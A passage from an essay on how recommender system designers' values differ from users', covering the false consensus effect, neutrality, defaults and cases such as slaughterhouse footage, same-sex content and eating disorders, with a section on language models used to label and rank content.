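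Later research supports the basic finding. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reports that a 1985 review of 115 tests found a moderate effect. In *Many Labs 2*, in 2018, Klein, Vianello and colleagues tried to replicate 28 psychological findings with volunteers from 36 countries and territories, and only 15 held up. False consensus was one of the 15, according to FORRT's replication database entry *The "false consensus effect"*.

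People show the false consensus effect when they estimate more support for their own view than people who disagree with them do. As *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* explains, they need not think that most others agree with them. A vegan designer may know that vegans are a minority and still guess that 15% of users are vegan when a meat-eating colleague guesses 5%. It is reasonable to use oneself as evidence when there is nothing better to go on, but it is a mistake to give one person's reaction so much weight when the company could ask thousands of users.

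Software companies often encourage employees to use the company's own products, which helps them find bugs but can also strengthen the mistaken assumption that users share their values. An employee who opens a recommender on her own account sees a feed tailored to her. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Luzsa and Mayr in which people who saw news feeds that matched their views and displayed likes overestimated how much of the public agreed with them. People who were very interested in the topic were more sceptical of these cues.

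None of these studies tested designers of recommender systems, but the bias seems to persist even in people whose jobs depend on understanding the public. Zubrod and colleagues report that Furnas and LaPira found it in 2024 among lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political professionals, whose estimates of public opinion leaned towards their own views.

### Would users agree after reflection?

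A survey mostly collects people's first answers, and people change their minds. If a parent objects to a sex-education series only because of a factual mistake, good evidence could win her over. A user with an eating disorder may click on dieting videos at night but say on a calm day that she doesn't want them. A designer can then cite her own considered judgement as a reason to hold them back.

Predicting a judgement that the user has never made is much riskier. The designer can test her prediction by giving the parent the research and some time, then asking again. If the parent still objects, the prediction was wrong about that parent. If the designer replies that the parent can't have thought about it properly because she still disagrees, the designer's claim can no longer be tested.

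The parent can make the same argument about the designer. She may think he would see the point of modesty if he reflected on how he wants his own children to grow up. To justify giving his values more weight than hers, he would have to show that they have survived more scrutiny, and working in the industry doesn't guarantee that.

In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) asked 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents to talk through three ethical dilemmas. In one, an agent that buys supplies for a company has started to favour suppliers with lower emissions, which raises the customer's costs. Participants had to say whether this feature should be compulsory, on by default or off by default. Most seldom argued from ethical values. Some appealed to the law, business interests and the customer's right to decide, others to technical safeguards and human review, and others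 to a duty to do more than the law requires. One software engineer asked whether the note-taking program OneNote would be at fault if he used it to plan a robbery.

These are respectable reasons, and leaving a decision to the customer can be an ethical position. The sample was tiny, and sorting the answers into types took a lot of interpretation. Still, a product's makers may have chosen its settings by asking what was legal and what the customer wanted, so it would be a mistake to treat those settings as the result of long moral reflection.

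Even if the prediction is correct and the parent would change her mind after a year of reading and discussion, she hasn't changed it yet. If a service treats her as if she had, she will think, with some justification, that it is ignoring what she believes.

### Being right and having the authority to decide

The designer may say that none of this matters because her values are right. If she opposes factory farming and moral realists are correct, she may be right even though most users disagree.

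Even if a designer's ethical views are right, she needs a further reason why her judgement should govern what others see. A man may be right that his neighbour drinks too much, but that doesn't entitle him to lock up the neighbour's wine. The political philosopher David Estlund called the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy" in *Democratic Authority* (2008).

Several things could justify a designer in applying values that some users don't share. Users may have agreed to it, as people do when they sign up to a vegan recipe app that never suggests steak. The law may require the company to decide, or a recommendation may threaten somebody other than the person who receives it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher of law Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally justified if people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying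 it than by deciding for themselves. A service whose doctors remove fake cancer cures might pass that test, because sick users want to get better and the doctors know more about how. The test is much harder to pass when a parent and a designer disagree about blasphemy, because they also don't agree on how to recognise an expert.

The designer can reply that the service has to rank bullfights somewhere, and that if promoting them is wrong, she shouldn't have to take part just because users like them. A bookseller can refuse to display a book she thinks is vile without claiming any authority over her customers. This argument is strong when the company is deciding what to promote and people can easily go elsewhere. It is weaker when the company hides something that users have asked for, or when it runs the only service that most people in a country use.

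The designer can also ask whether she would accept her own argument from someone else. If a devout investor bought the video service and removed the cartoon about a girl with two mothers because he was sure he was right, she would probably want a better reason than his certainty. She could answer that he is wrong and she is right. That may be true, but the parent has no reason to accept it, and the investor would say the same about her.

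### When a language model does the judging

A team that removes its own opinions from the design process can still reintroduce them through its tools. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can now label films, rank items or suggest what a new feature should do. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) watched 18 designers use AI tools to sketch new products. The designers reasoned about how a tool's built-in assumptions might pass into the product and then to its users. If a tool's suggestions tend to favour efficiency, for example, the resulting product may too, and everyone may forget where the idea came from.

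Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, gave LLMs the tasks from Jakesch and colleagues' survey and compared their answers with those of the public and the practitioners. They screened 23 models, used 15 in the main tasks and focused on the eight that answered most consistently. The table shows average results for those eight. A correlation of 1 means that a model ranked everything in the same order as the people did, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated.

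| Task | Correlation with the US public | Correlation with AI practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the five most important values | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Rating values in particular settings | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Deciding between conflicting values | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Yamani and colleagues conclude that LLMs are generally closer to practitioners than to the public. The task of choosing five values clearly supports this, since the eight models together chose the same five as practitioners and included fairness in 99% of runs. The other two tasks hardly support it. In the ratings, three of the eight models were closer to the public, and so was the average. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones may lean differently. Yamani and colleagues suggest that developers' values may enter the models through the training data or the people who rate the models' answers, but they couldn't establish the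 cause.

Researchers asked LLMs to rate six values, then to rank software requirements that each stood for one of those values. They did this for four products, including one that predicts which music playlists will succeed. A value's rank among the requirements matched its rank in the model's earlier ratings only 17.7% of the time, close to the roughly 16.7% expected by chance. When asked directly, the models tended to put fairness and privacy above performance, but for three of the four products they ranked performance first or second. A team therefore can't find out how an LLM will rank films by asking which values it considers important.

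Suppose the video service asks an LLM to mark films as "suitable for families". Unless the instructions define the phrase, the model has to supply a standard, and it may apply much the same one to every film in the catalogue. If that standard is close to the designers' own, staff who check a few hundred labels will agree with nearly all of them and conclude that the model is accurate, even though the parent might have disagreed with one in five. The people checking the labels should therefore include some who are likely to object to them.

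The same problem can be harder to notice in a ranking, because a film that an LLM has moved from third place to thirtieth carries no label that anyone could dispute. The team can write down the standard it wants the model to use, then show users from different groups the results alongside those from a version that follows another standard.

Asking an LLM to play the users is a poor way to find out whether they share the designers' values. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports a series of psychology experiments in which an earlier GPT model simulated the participants. In the false-consensus experiment, the simulated participants overestimated how many people would make the same choices they did, as real people do.

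### A test that a team can run

A team can check how far its values differ from its users' by asking both groups the same questions. The questionnaire from Jakesch and colleagues is a good start because it includes a film recommender and makes people choose between values. The team should add decisions from its own service, such as whether to recommend the sex-education series to fifteen-year-olds by default. It should ask separately what people want to see and what they think is acceptable for the service to recommend to others.

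1. Staff answer the questions, then guess how users will answer them.
2. Users answer the same questions in the same words. The sample includes people who seldom open the app and, if possible, some who have left.
3. The team compares staff with each group of users, and not just with the average user.
4. It interviews a few people from each group to find out what they meant by words such as "fair" or "harmful".
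5. It checks the results against complaints and against what users do to get round the system.

Suppose 85% of staff would recommend the series by default, and staff guess that 75% of users agree, but only 55% do. Their guess is 20 points too high overall, and it could be further off for some groups. If 40% of users are religious, the 55% could come from 25% support among them and 75% among everyone else. The staff's guess would then be right for secular users but 50 points too high for religious ones.

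A random sample may include too few people from small groups to measure their views accurately. The smallest group that Gürkan and Suchow found made up about 8% of respondents. A random sample of 200 users would include about 16 people from a group that size, and a percentage based on 16 answers can easily be off by 25 points. Surveying 100 people from each group would reduce the margin to about ten points. The team should also look for groups in the answers themselves, as Gürkan and Suchow did, because users may not divide by age or religion. If the budget is small, the team can test the questions on crowdworkers first, since their priorities in the US survey were close to the public's.

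Complaints and workarounds can reveal a mismatch that the questionnaire missed. Some users in the Chinese interviews skipped the top results because they didn't trust them. Others refused to let the app use their data, and one said that irrelevant categories were pushing him to leave. On the video service, the team might look for parents who keep a separate account for their children, vegans who block one cooking channel after another, or teenagers who search for a series that the system never recommends. Each of these behaviors can have other causes, so the team has to ask the users about them. A lack of complaints is only weak evidence that users share the designers' values, since people who have left no longer write in.

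A difference in values doesn't show which side is right. Jakesch and colleagues warn against concluding that safety should come before autonomy just because most respondents say so. They suggest that practitioners could instead be required to justify any choice that goes against a widely held priority. The team would then have to write down why the sex-education series should be on by default when three-quarters of religious users object. The team might have a good reason, but the parent could at least read it and reply.

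### Does diverse hiring solve the problem?

A more varied staff would probably narrow the gap between practitioners' values and the public's, but not by enough to replace such a survey. Women and black respondents gave higher ratings to most of the values in the US survey, and they were scarcer among practitioners, of whom 40% were women and 2.2% were black, compared with 52% and 15% of the public. But Jakesch and colleagues estimate that these differences in gender and race explain only about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. Political leaning explains about 27% of the difference over fairness, and companies seldom have politics in mind when they talk about diverse hiring.

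Background is also a poor guide to what an individual thinks. The setting, the respondent's group, demographics, politics and experience together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in people's ratings. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance, which surprised the researchers. A manager who hires someone from a minority may therefore be wrong to expect her to speak up for fairness.

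New employees are also prone to the false-consensus effect. *A Replication Of Stern, West, And Schmitt (2014)* (2021) tested 1,005 people and found that liberals, moderates and conservatives all overestimated how much their own political group agreed, conservatives the most and liberals the least. If the video service hires a conservative to tell it what conservatives think, she will probably overestimate how many of them agree with her. She will also differ from most conservative parents in having chosen to work at a technology company.

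Mixed teams may still make better guesses than uniform ones. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, a German study of opinions about asylum, found that people whose sources of information mostly agreed with them overestimated agreement with their views more than people with mixed sources did. The comparison can't show which caused which, and the finding may not apply to workplaces. But a colleague who disagrees can at least stop a team from treating a question as settled. A devout parent on the staff might notice that nobody has tried strict mode on an account that parents and children share. The company would still have to survey parents to find out how many want it on by default.

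## What each user should choose and what needs a common rule

If 40% of households told the video service in a survey that they want strict mode, the company still wouldn't know whether to let each household decide or to set one rule for everybody. Philosophers and designers have given six main answers to that question, and each depends on premises that some users reject.

### Leaving it to users, up to the point of harm

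The simplest answer is to let users decide. Its defenders think that adults usually know what suits them better than a company does, and that the choice is theirs even when they don't. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) describes a news recommender built on this view. It would tell people about prominent issues, especially at election time, and otherwise follow their tastes. Someone could see mostly cat videos and celebrity news, as long as that was their own choice.

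*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) distinguishes autonomy as a right from autonomy as a capacity. The right forbids others to override a person's decisions arbitrarily, while the capacity is roughly the ability to act on motives one recognises as one's own and to respond to good reasons. Someone who falls for fake news keeps the right but has lost some of the capacity, at least for the moment. A service that simply follows clicks could therefore respect users' right to choose while weakening their capacity to choose well.

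The bigger problem is that personal settings can't satisfy convictions about what other people see, such as the vegan's objection to bullfights. A platform that tells her everyone controls their own feed is siding with people who think bullfighting is a matter of private taste.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use its power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. A service that followed Mill would recommend the blasphemous comedy, because people who find it offensive can skip it, but would not recommend a video that gives out a woman's home address. Mill did not apply this principle to children.

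His principle only works once somebody has decided what counts as harm and whose harm counts. The vegan thinks the bull counts, so a bullfight plainly does harm. The parent may say that a culture full of pornography harms her children even if they never watch any. The principle is also harder to apply at scale. If one viewer in a million copies a dangerous stunt, a man who shows the video to his friends is very unlikely to cause harm, but a service that recommends it to 50 million people should expect about 50 imitators.

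### Rules that people could accept for different reasons

John Rawls wanted rules that people could support without first agreeing about God or the good life. He called the result an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks endorse the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted it with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win.

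The underlying test, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, is that a coercive law is justified to a group if and only if every member has sufficient reason to endorse it. Some philosophers require reasons that everyone can share or at least access. Others allow people to have different reasons, as when one person trades apples for another's bananas and both are content.

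Suppose the video service stops recommending clips that humiliate identifiable children. The parent supports this because she believes every child is made in God's image, the liberal because the clips harm the child, and the vegan because they are cruel to someone who can't fight back. The rule is acceptable if it's enough for each user to have their own reason to support it. If they must share a reason, the company should cite the harm to the child in its explanation and leave out God.

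The test runs into trouble when someone sincerely rejects every proposed rule. Philosophers usually reply by asking what people would endorse if they had better information or reasoned more carefully, but then the company is again relying on an agreement its users never gave. When no law passes the test, a state can often leave the matter alone, but the service still has to rank one film above another. The test is therefore better for checking a proposed rule than for producing a ranking.

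It was also meant for governments. Rawls applied it to constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice, which are very different from what to show on a home page. A streaming company whose customers can cancel next month needs less justification for its decisions than a parliament does. A platform that most of a country depends on is somewhere in between.

### Local norms, the operator's mission and the good life

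A company can also follow the norms of the place where it operates. *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* describes a 2011 proposal by Souali, El Afia and Faizi for an "ethical database" of a region's generally accepted norms, which would filter the recommendations made there. There is a decent case for this, because people who live together have worked out over generations what they will show children, while a company on another continent knows little about those norms and bears none of the consequences. But a gay nineteen-year-old in a conservative town lives there too, and a filter built from its generally accepted norms would not serve him. Even if moral relativism were true, the company would still have to choose which group's standards to apply.

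Vrijenhoek and colleagues think each media company should choose, according to its mission, which of four models of democracy to serve. They say none is inherently better than another. A liberal recommender would follow people's tastes. A participatory one would give everyone the same topics, though not the same articles, so that citizens can take part in public life. A deliberative one would present many viewpoints in a calm tone. A critical one would promote marginalised voices, even shrill ones.

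On this view, a church could run a devout video service and an animal charity could run a vegan one, as long as they said so. But openness alone doesn't justify much. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) imagines forty search engines, each with under 3% of the market, some of which openly favour their own products. That seems fair enough, because people can use another one. When Google did something similar, for which the EU fined it €2.42 billion, it seemed unfair in large part because Google was dominant.

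The most ambitious proposal is that a recommender should help people live well. In *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*, Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) start from eudaemonia, the ancient idea that the highest ethical goal is a flourishing life, lived according to one's values. Books, friends, hobbies and jobs shape a person's character, so recommenders already influence moral development when they influence which of these people choose. Rodriguez and Watkins think designers should exert that influence on purpose.

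They planned to link public data about films, books, people, places and other subjects, so that a system with data on more than films could suggest the right beach novel. They counted 89 linked data sets with about 4.5 billion connections between items. The system would also record how a person's well-being changed with what they did. In its most advanced form, it would meet needs before the person felt them, and the person would take on faith that the algorithm's choices were best. The companion paper, *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 1* (2009), raises the possibility that algorithms could plan someone's life better than the person, their family or their community could.

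Milano and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a recommender around a correct account of the good life, since thousands of years of reflection haven't settled what a good human life is. Even if we had a correct account, we might not be justified in imposing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out the argument that respecting people as rational agents means giving them reasons they could accept, which a state fails to do when it promotes a disputed ideal. Perfectionists, who think the state may promote good ways of living, reply that respecting a person doesn't require respecting every view she holds, because she can change her mind. Martha Nussbaum answers that people's deepest doctrines are so much a part of them that a government demeans them when it denigrates those doctrines.

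Milder versions of perfectionism avoid some of this. Mang, in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, defends measures such as spending tax money on the arts, which coerce people only indirectly. A perfectionist can also accept that there are many good lives and stay neutral among those we can't rank by reason. The video service might do something similar by letting people pick a goal, such as learning Spanish or watching less television at night, and recommending videos that serve it. It would then promote the user's own idea of a good life, which leaves much more of the choice to the user than Rodriguez and Watkins had in mind.

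### Three meanings of neutrality

A company that finds all six answers too partisan may promise to be neutral instead. Phillips-Brown quotes the heads of Google, Meta and X all professing some form of neutrality. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes several things such a promise could mean. He is writing about states and rival ideas of the good life, but his distinctions also apply well to companies.

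A policy has a neutral aim if nobody adopts it to help or hinder a particular way of life. It has neutral effects if every way of life does as well relative to its rivals as it would have under some suitable baseline. It treats ways of life equally if it accommodates each as much as the others, regardless of how successful each then becomes.

Patten illustrates the difference with a council that opens a field to any team sport. Many people want to play softball but only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers never have enough players for a game. The council has treated both sports equally, but the effects are unequal. In another of his cases, a government gives the majority's religion official status in the hope of making the state more widely accepted, and takes no view on whether the religion is true. That aim is neutral in the relevant sense, but few people outside the religion would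 call the treatment equal.

Suppose the video service ranks everything by how likely people are to finish it, in order to keep subscribers. Nobody at the company wants to hurt religion, and the same formula applies to sermons and sitcoms, but sermons still end up lower in the ranking. If the company then also cuts sermons' scores by a quarter because advertisers are nervous, its aim is still only to make money, but it no longer treats religious and secular programmes equally.

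### Why no ranking is neutral in its effects

The argument can be put in five steps:

1. A screen has few good places, so whatever lifts one film pushes another down.
2. To call the result neutral, the company needs a baseline that says how much exposure each side should get.
3. Several baselines are reasonable, and they conflict.
4. The goal of making good recommendations doesn't pick out one of them.
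5. So whichever baseline the company uses, some group does worse than it would have done under another reasonable one.

Suppose the service has 80 secular films and 20 religious ones, 40% of its users are religious, and it has 100 places to fill. Religious films get 20 places if every film has an equal chance, 40 if places are divided according to the share of users with each outlook, and 50 if each outlook gets the same number. The parent and the liberal can therefore each choose a baseline by which the company is treating them unfairly.

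Phillips-Brown uses search engines to argue for the fourth step. Relevance has several dimensions. One page about hurricanes may be long and informative but describe an obscure storm, while another is brief and describes a famous one. No weighting of these dimensions is the correct one for a child who is merely curious about hurricanes, so the engine's designers have to choose between the pages on some other ground.

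Picking at random doesn't help. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws one name from all six, the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it tosses a coin to choose the party and then draws a name from that party, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can't be fair both between candidates and between parties.

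Unequal effects can also occur without anyone planning them. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a multi-year experiment with nearly two million Twitter users, in which the timeline algorithm of the time amplified mainstream right-leaning political content more than left-leaning content. That result doesn't show what anyone at Twitter intended. Rawls thought neutral effects were impossible for states as well, and according to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he called it futile to try to counteract these effects.

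Patten adds that liberals don't usually think they should. Free speech and free choice of religion make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive, and hardly anyone proposes to compensate them. So doing badly under a ranking isn't enough to give a minority a valid complaint.

### How close a recommender can get

If neutrality is impossible, a company might conclude that it can stop trying. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, disagree. They accept that full neutrality is out of reach, partly because even doing nothing tends to favour the stronger side, but they take from Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees. They propose eight ways for a language model to get closer to it. Several have a counterpart in a recommender:

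- The model refuses to answer, as a service might recommend no political videos at all. This is safe and easy to understand, but people lose things they need, such as information about their rights.
- The model gives all the reasonable viewpoints. Somebody has to decide which are reasonable, and the user may get too much to read or a weak case dressed up as an equal one.
- The model labels its own bias. People then know about it, though it may influence them all the same.
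- The model answers everyone alike, which is fair but rules out personalisation.
- The model mirrors each user's leanings, which gives people what they want and may harden what they already think.
- Many differently biased systems exist side by side, and people choose among them. This needs real competition and honest labels.

The fourth and fifth of these conflict, though each could arguably be called "neutral". A personalised feed is usually closer to mirroring.

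*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made the idea measurable. It defined an answer to a political question as neutral if no other answer could win more approval from one side without losing some from the other, and if, among the answers that met this condition, it had the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

The researchers took 200 questions from Reddit on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control, and collected 1,600 answers to them from language models. Then 7,434 people each rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. A score of 0 means strong disapproval and 1 means strong approval.

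| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, with no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, with no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's ordinary answers and the two-sided answers have the same tiny gap, but both sides liked the two-sided answers better. On this definition, then, Grok's ordinary answers were balanced but not neutral. The two-sided answer was the most neutral of the eight on 60% of the issues, and people's approval of it was, on average, less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their side.

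Some losses were larger than the averages, such as the 26% loss for conservatives on abortion. The researchers attributed such large drops to people disapproving of including the other side at all. One participant wrote that school vouchers simply don't have two sides.

The result is encouraging, but it concerns short written answers. Language models now rank feeds too, and *Polarization by Default* (2026) reports that the model Grok was ranking both of X's main feeds by November 2025. Still, a parent who approves of a paragraph explaining the liberal's view may not want every second film to express it. The method also counts only the views of people who answer the questions, so a pair of videos about bullfighting could win equal approval from fans and critics without anyone considering the bull's interests.

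A company can honestly make a narrower promise, which Phillips-Brown calls local neutrality. Under it, values of one named kind play no part in the ranking. The video service could promise that its owner's religion and politics don't affect any score, and an auditor could check this. A small party might still suffer because the formula rewards whatever is already well known. Phillips-Brown argues that the party would have grounds to complain, since the company could just as well have given fame less weight. So the company should also measure which groups its formula pushes down and be ready to explain why.

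### Four questions for each decision

The six answers suit different decisions, and a designer can combine them by asking four questions about any disputed item or rule.

1. Whom does the item affect? The list should include the people who appear in it, those it describes and any animals, as well as those who watch.
2. Can one user's feed change without changing anyone else's? If it can, and nobody else stands to suffer serious harm, the user should decide.
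3. Are rights at stake, or are children likely to see it? If so, the company needs a common rule or at least a protective default, and should look for one that people could accept from different starting points.
4. Is the dispute about facts or values? The company can check a factual claim, then label it or stop promoting it. When the dispute is about values, more evidence won't end it, and the company should say which value it has put first.

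Whatever the answers, the company should use the mildest measure that works, such as a warning, and delete an item only when nothing milder is enough.

The company can still use local norms to write labels that people in a region will understand and to choose defaults there. Its mission can also guide what it recommends, and Phillips-Brown's distinction between overriding and supplementing relevance is useful here. A value overrides relevance if it is used to rank a less relevant page above a more relevant one, and supplements relevance if it is used only to choose between pages when neither is more relevant overall. A public broadcaster might use its mission to choose between two documentaries that would suit a viewer about equally well. It should have a much stronger reason if it ranks what she asked for well below what it thinks she needs.

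This procedure isn't neutral either. It starts from individual choice and makes exceptions, which someone who believes that a whole community answers to God for what it watches wouldn't do. We can still defend it because it lets people with very different convictions each get a good part of what they want. The parent may well find that too little, and the company shouldn't pretend she has agreed to the procedure.

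### Slaughterhouse footage

The film affects viewers, some of whom will be distressed, and the workers in it, who may not have agreed to appear. It also affects animals if it changes what people eat. Feeds can differ between users, so each adult can decide whether to watch. The service should put a warning on the film, turn off autoplay for it and keep it out of young children's recommendations.

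Part of the dispute is factual. A farmer may say the footage is ten years old or that the plant broke the law. The company can check both claims and add the date and place. The farmer and the vegan will still disagree about whether killing pigs is wrong, but the company doesn't have to settle that question to rank the film.

To treat films equally, a service that recommends graphic war documentaries to adults who like documentaries should do the same with an equally graphic film about slaughterhouses. If it restricts the slaughterhouse film more tightly, it needs a reason other than that most of its customers eat meat and would rather not know how animals are slaughtered.

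The vegan will say that this isn't enough, because the people who most need to see the film will never choose it. A service with a participatory mission might agree, and occasionally show everyone articles or films about farming from several points of view. An entertainment service has less reason to do so. Neither has to promote bullfights, and many meat-eaters could accept a rule against promoting cruelty for fun.

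### Same-sex relationships in a conservative region

Suppose most families in the region don't want their children to see the cartoon about a girl with two mothers. Because feeds can vary, each household can decide for its own young children. The company doesn't need to hide the cartoon from the whole region to satisfy a parent who objects, and hiding it would deny gay viewers, and children who have two mothers, the chance to see people like them.

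Some objections are factual, such as the belief that watching a cartoon changes a child's sexual orientation, and the company can point to research on that. Others are religious, and research is irrelevant to them. Labels should also treat couples equally. If a kiss between a man and a woman is labeled "romance", a kiss between two women should be too, and neither should be labeled "adult" unless both are.

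Whether the company should offer a filter specifically for same-sex couples is a harder question. The liberal will say that the filter insults gay people by treating them as a contaminant, like nudity or gore. The parent will answer that she may choose her own children's films and is asking for nothing that affects his. As a compromise, the company could let her block individual titles or follow a list made by her church, so that she gets her filter without the company building one against a group, though some gay users would object even to that.

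If the law requires a company to withhold titles, it should withhold only those and, if it legally can, tell users that titles are missing. Safety may also limit what the service recommends. On a shared television, a row of gay romances can suggest to a teenager's family that he is gay when he has good reason to hide it, so the service should let him keep such films out of view without losing access to them.

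### Dieting videos and an eating disorder

A person with an eating disorder might ask for dieting videos. The request mainly affects her, and her feed can change without affecting anyone else's, so the first two questions point towards letting her decide. But the disorder may impair the capacity that makes her choices worth following. Bonicalzi and colleagues mention the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants the drug but wishes he didn't. If she has already asked not to see these videos, that earlier request should outweigh her current clicks.

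A user with an eating disorder often won't have told the platform about it, so the company would have to guess that she is ill. In their 2022 preprint on human values in recommenders, Stray and colleagues note that privacy suggests a platform shouldn't infer diseases, even where early help would do some good. The guess will also often be wrong. Suppose 2% of users have an eating disorder, and a model detects 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it will flag 160 who are ill and 490 who aren't, so only about a quarter of those flagged have the disorder.

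Given those odds, the company should stick to measures that do little harm to people it has flagged by mistake. It can stop recommending extreme dieting videos unasked, and if it does this for everyone, it doesn't need to diagnose anyone. When somebody searches for the videos, it can put ones about recovery first. Phillips-Brown discusses a similar case, in which a search engine ranks pages that dissuade people from suicide above comparably relevant ones that describe methods. He calls this a nudge because it changes only the order of the options. For children, the company can go further and refuse to show the dieting videos, because even people who firmly believe in autonomy seldom think a twelve-year-old should decide this alone.

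### A request for content that degrades a group

Suppose a user asks for videos claiming that Jews are vermin. His feed can differ from other people's, and he knows exactly what he wants. Phillips-Brown quotes the legal scholar James Grimmelmann on Google, which was criticized both for showing antisemitic sites to Americans and for not showing them to Germans. Grimmelmann thought that helping people find what they want is a great social good, and that telling them what they should see intrudes on their autonomy.

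But the videos also affect people who never asked for them. A man who watches fifty of them may treat his neighbours differently, and the neighbours can't prevent that by changing their own settings. Patten gives another reason not to recommend the videos. He thinks neutrality rests on people's fair opportunity to live by their own ideas of a good life, so an outlook that would deny others that opportunity has no claim to neutral treatment. The company should have a common rule against recommending such videos to anyone. Whether they stay available to people who search for them is a separate question, and countries' laws differ on it.

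The rule will be hard to apply in borderline cases. A documentary about Nazi propaganda shows the same images for the opposite purpose, and the vegan may enjoy jokes about farmers that farmers find degrading. The hardest case may be a sermon that calls gay sex a sin, which the parent hears as a moral judgement about conduct and the liberal hears as contempt for people. A rule against content that denies people's equal worth or encourages others to mistreat them would cover the vermin videos but not most sermons. Some gay users will think it allows too much, and they may be right about particular sermons.

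### Do choices help only the users who can handle them?

Much of this depends on people using their settings, which Milano and colleagues think is the main weakness of user-centred solutions. They argue that such solutions shift responsibility for protecting users from the company to the users themselves, who may have power in theory but be unable in practice to manage all the procedures. Those who understand the technology are better protected than those who don't. A user who filters out a kind of content also tells the company that it distresses her or offends her beliefs.

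Some evidence suggests that controls work less well than they seem to. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing could still make users more satisfied, and other research in which users failed to notice even large effects from controls that worked. A parent who turns on a control may therefore feel better without being any better protected.

The people who most need the video service's strict mode may be the least likely to find it. A mother who works two jobs and reads the menus in her third language has less time to search them than the liberal does. Her fourteen-year-old may know the menus better than either adult and turn strict mode off.

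Defenders of user choice can fairly reply that removing the settings wouldn't give the busy mother more protection. She would get only what the designers think best, and she may disagree with them about a lot. The objection to relying on settings is strongest where missing one can lead to serious harm, and there the company should protect everyone without being asked. It is reasonable to leave the steak filter to a vegan user, who will only be annoyed if she never finds it. But a child who comes across instructions for self-harm could be seriously hurt, and no company should be able to excuse itself by saying that his parents could have changed a setting.

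### What defaults can and can't do

A default falls between a common rule and a free choice, and it has a large effect even though anyone can change it. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. When there was no default and everyone had to answer, 79% said yes. A company that sets a default is therefore choosing for many of its users, and can't dismiss their complaints by saying that they were free to change it.

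The obvious rule is to set the default to what most people want. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 households want strict mode, 600 don't, and 30% of those with the wrong setting eventually change it. If strict mode is off by default, 280 households end up without a filter they wanted. If it is on by default, 420 end up with one they didn't want, so off is the better default if we only count households.

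The two mistakes may not be equally bad, however. Strict mode should be on by default if a young child seeing something frightening is more than one and a half times as bad as a household missing some films it would have liked. The parent would say it is ten times as bad, but the liberal would point to the teenager who never comes across the sex-education series and gets pregnant. So even choosing the default raises the same dispute about values that the settings were supposed to avoid.

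The company can make its defaults easier to live with by setting different ones for different accounts, such as strict for a profile that a parent has made for a six-year-old and open for an adult's. It can say what the default is and let people change it in one step, without a confirmation screen. It should also leave alone the settings that people have changed, including after an update, because resetting them without notice takes away the user's choice.

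The company can instead ask users what they want. The organ donor experiment suggests that many people have a view and will give it if asked. But few will answer fifty questions before watching a film, so the company should ask only about the two or three settings that divide its users most, such as nudity and what children may see. For the rest, it will have to work out what people probably want.

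## How to find out what a user's convictions are

A service can guess a user's convictions from what she does, or it can ask her. Asking takes up her time, so most services start by guessing, then add buttons, menus and text boxes for people willing to use them.

### Watching isn't agreeing

Recommender systems can collect huge amounts of data on users' behaviour without asking users to do anything extra. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how someone has engaged with similar content among the signals the system may use. Such data is good evidence of what users pay attention to and what they do out of habit. For example, someone who watches a baking show every Sunday will probably watch the next episode.

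Viewing records are weak evidence of conviction because people also watch what they condemn. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) points out that someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users enjoy bullfighting and 900 think it wrong. If 60% of the fans finish a bullfight clip and 20% of the opponents finish it in horror, that makes 60 fans and 180 opponents, so three-quarters of the people who appear interested in bullfighting think it is wrong.

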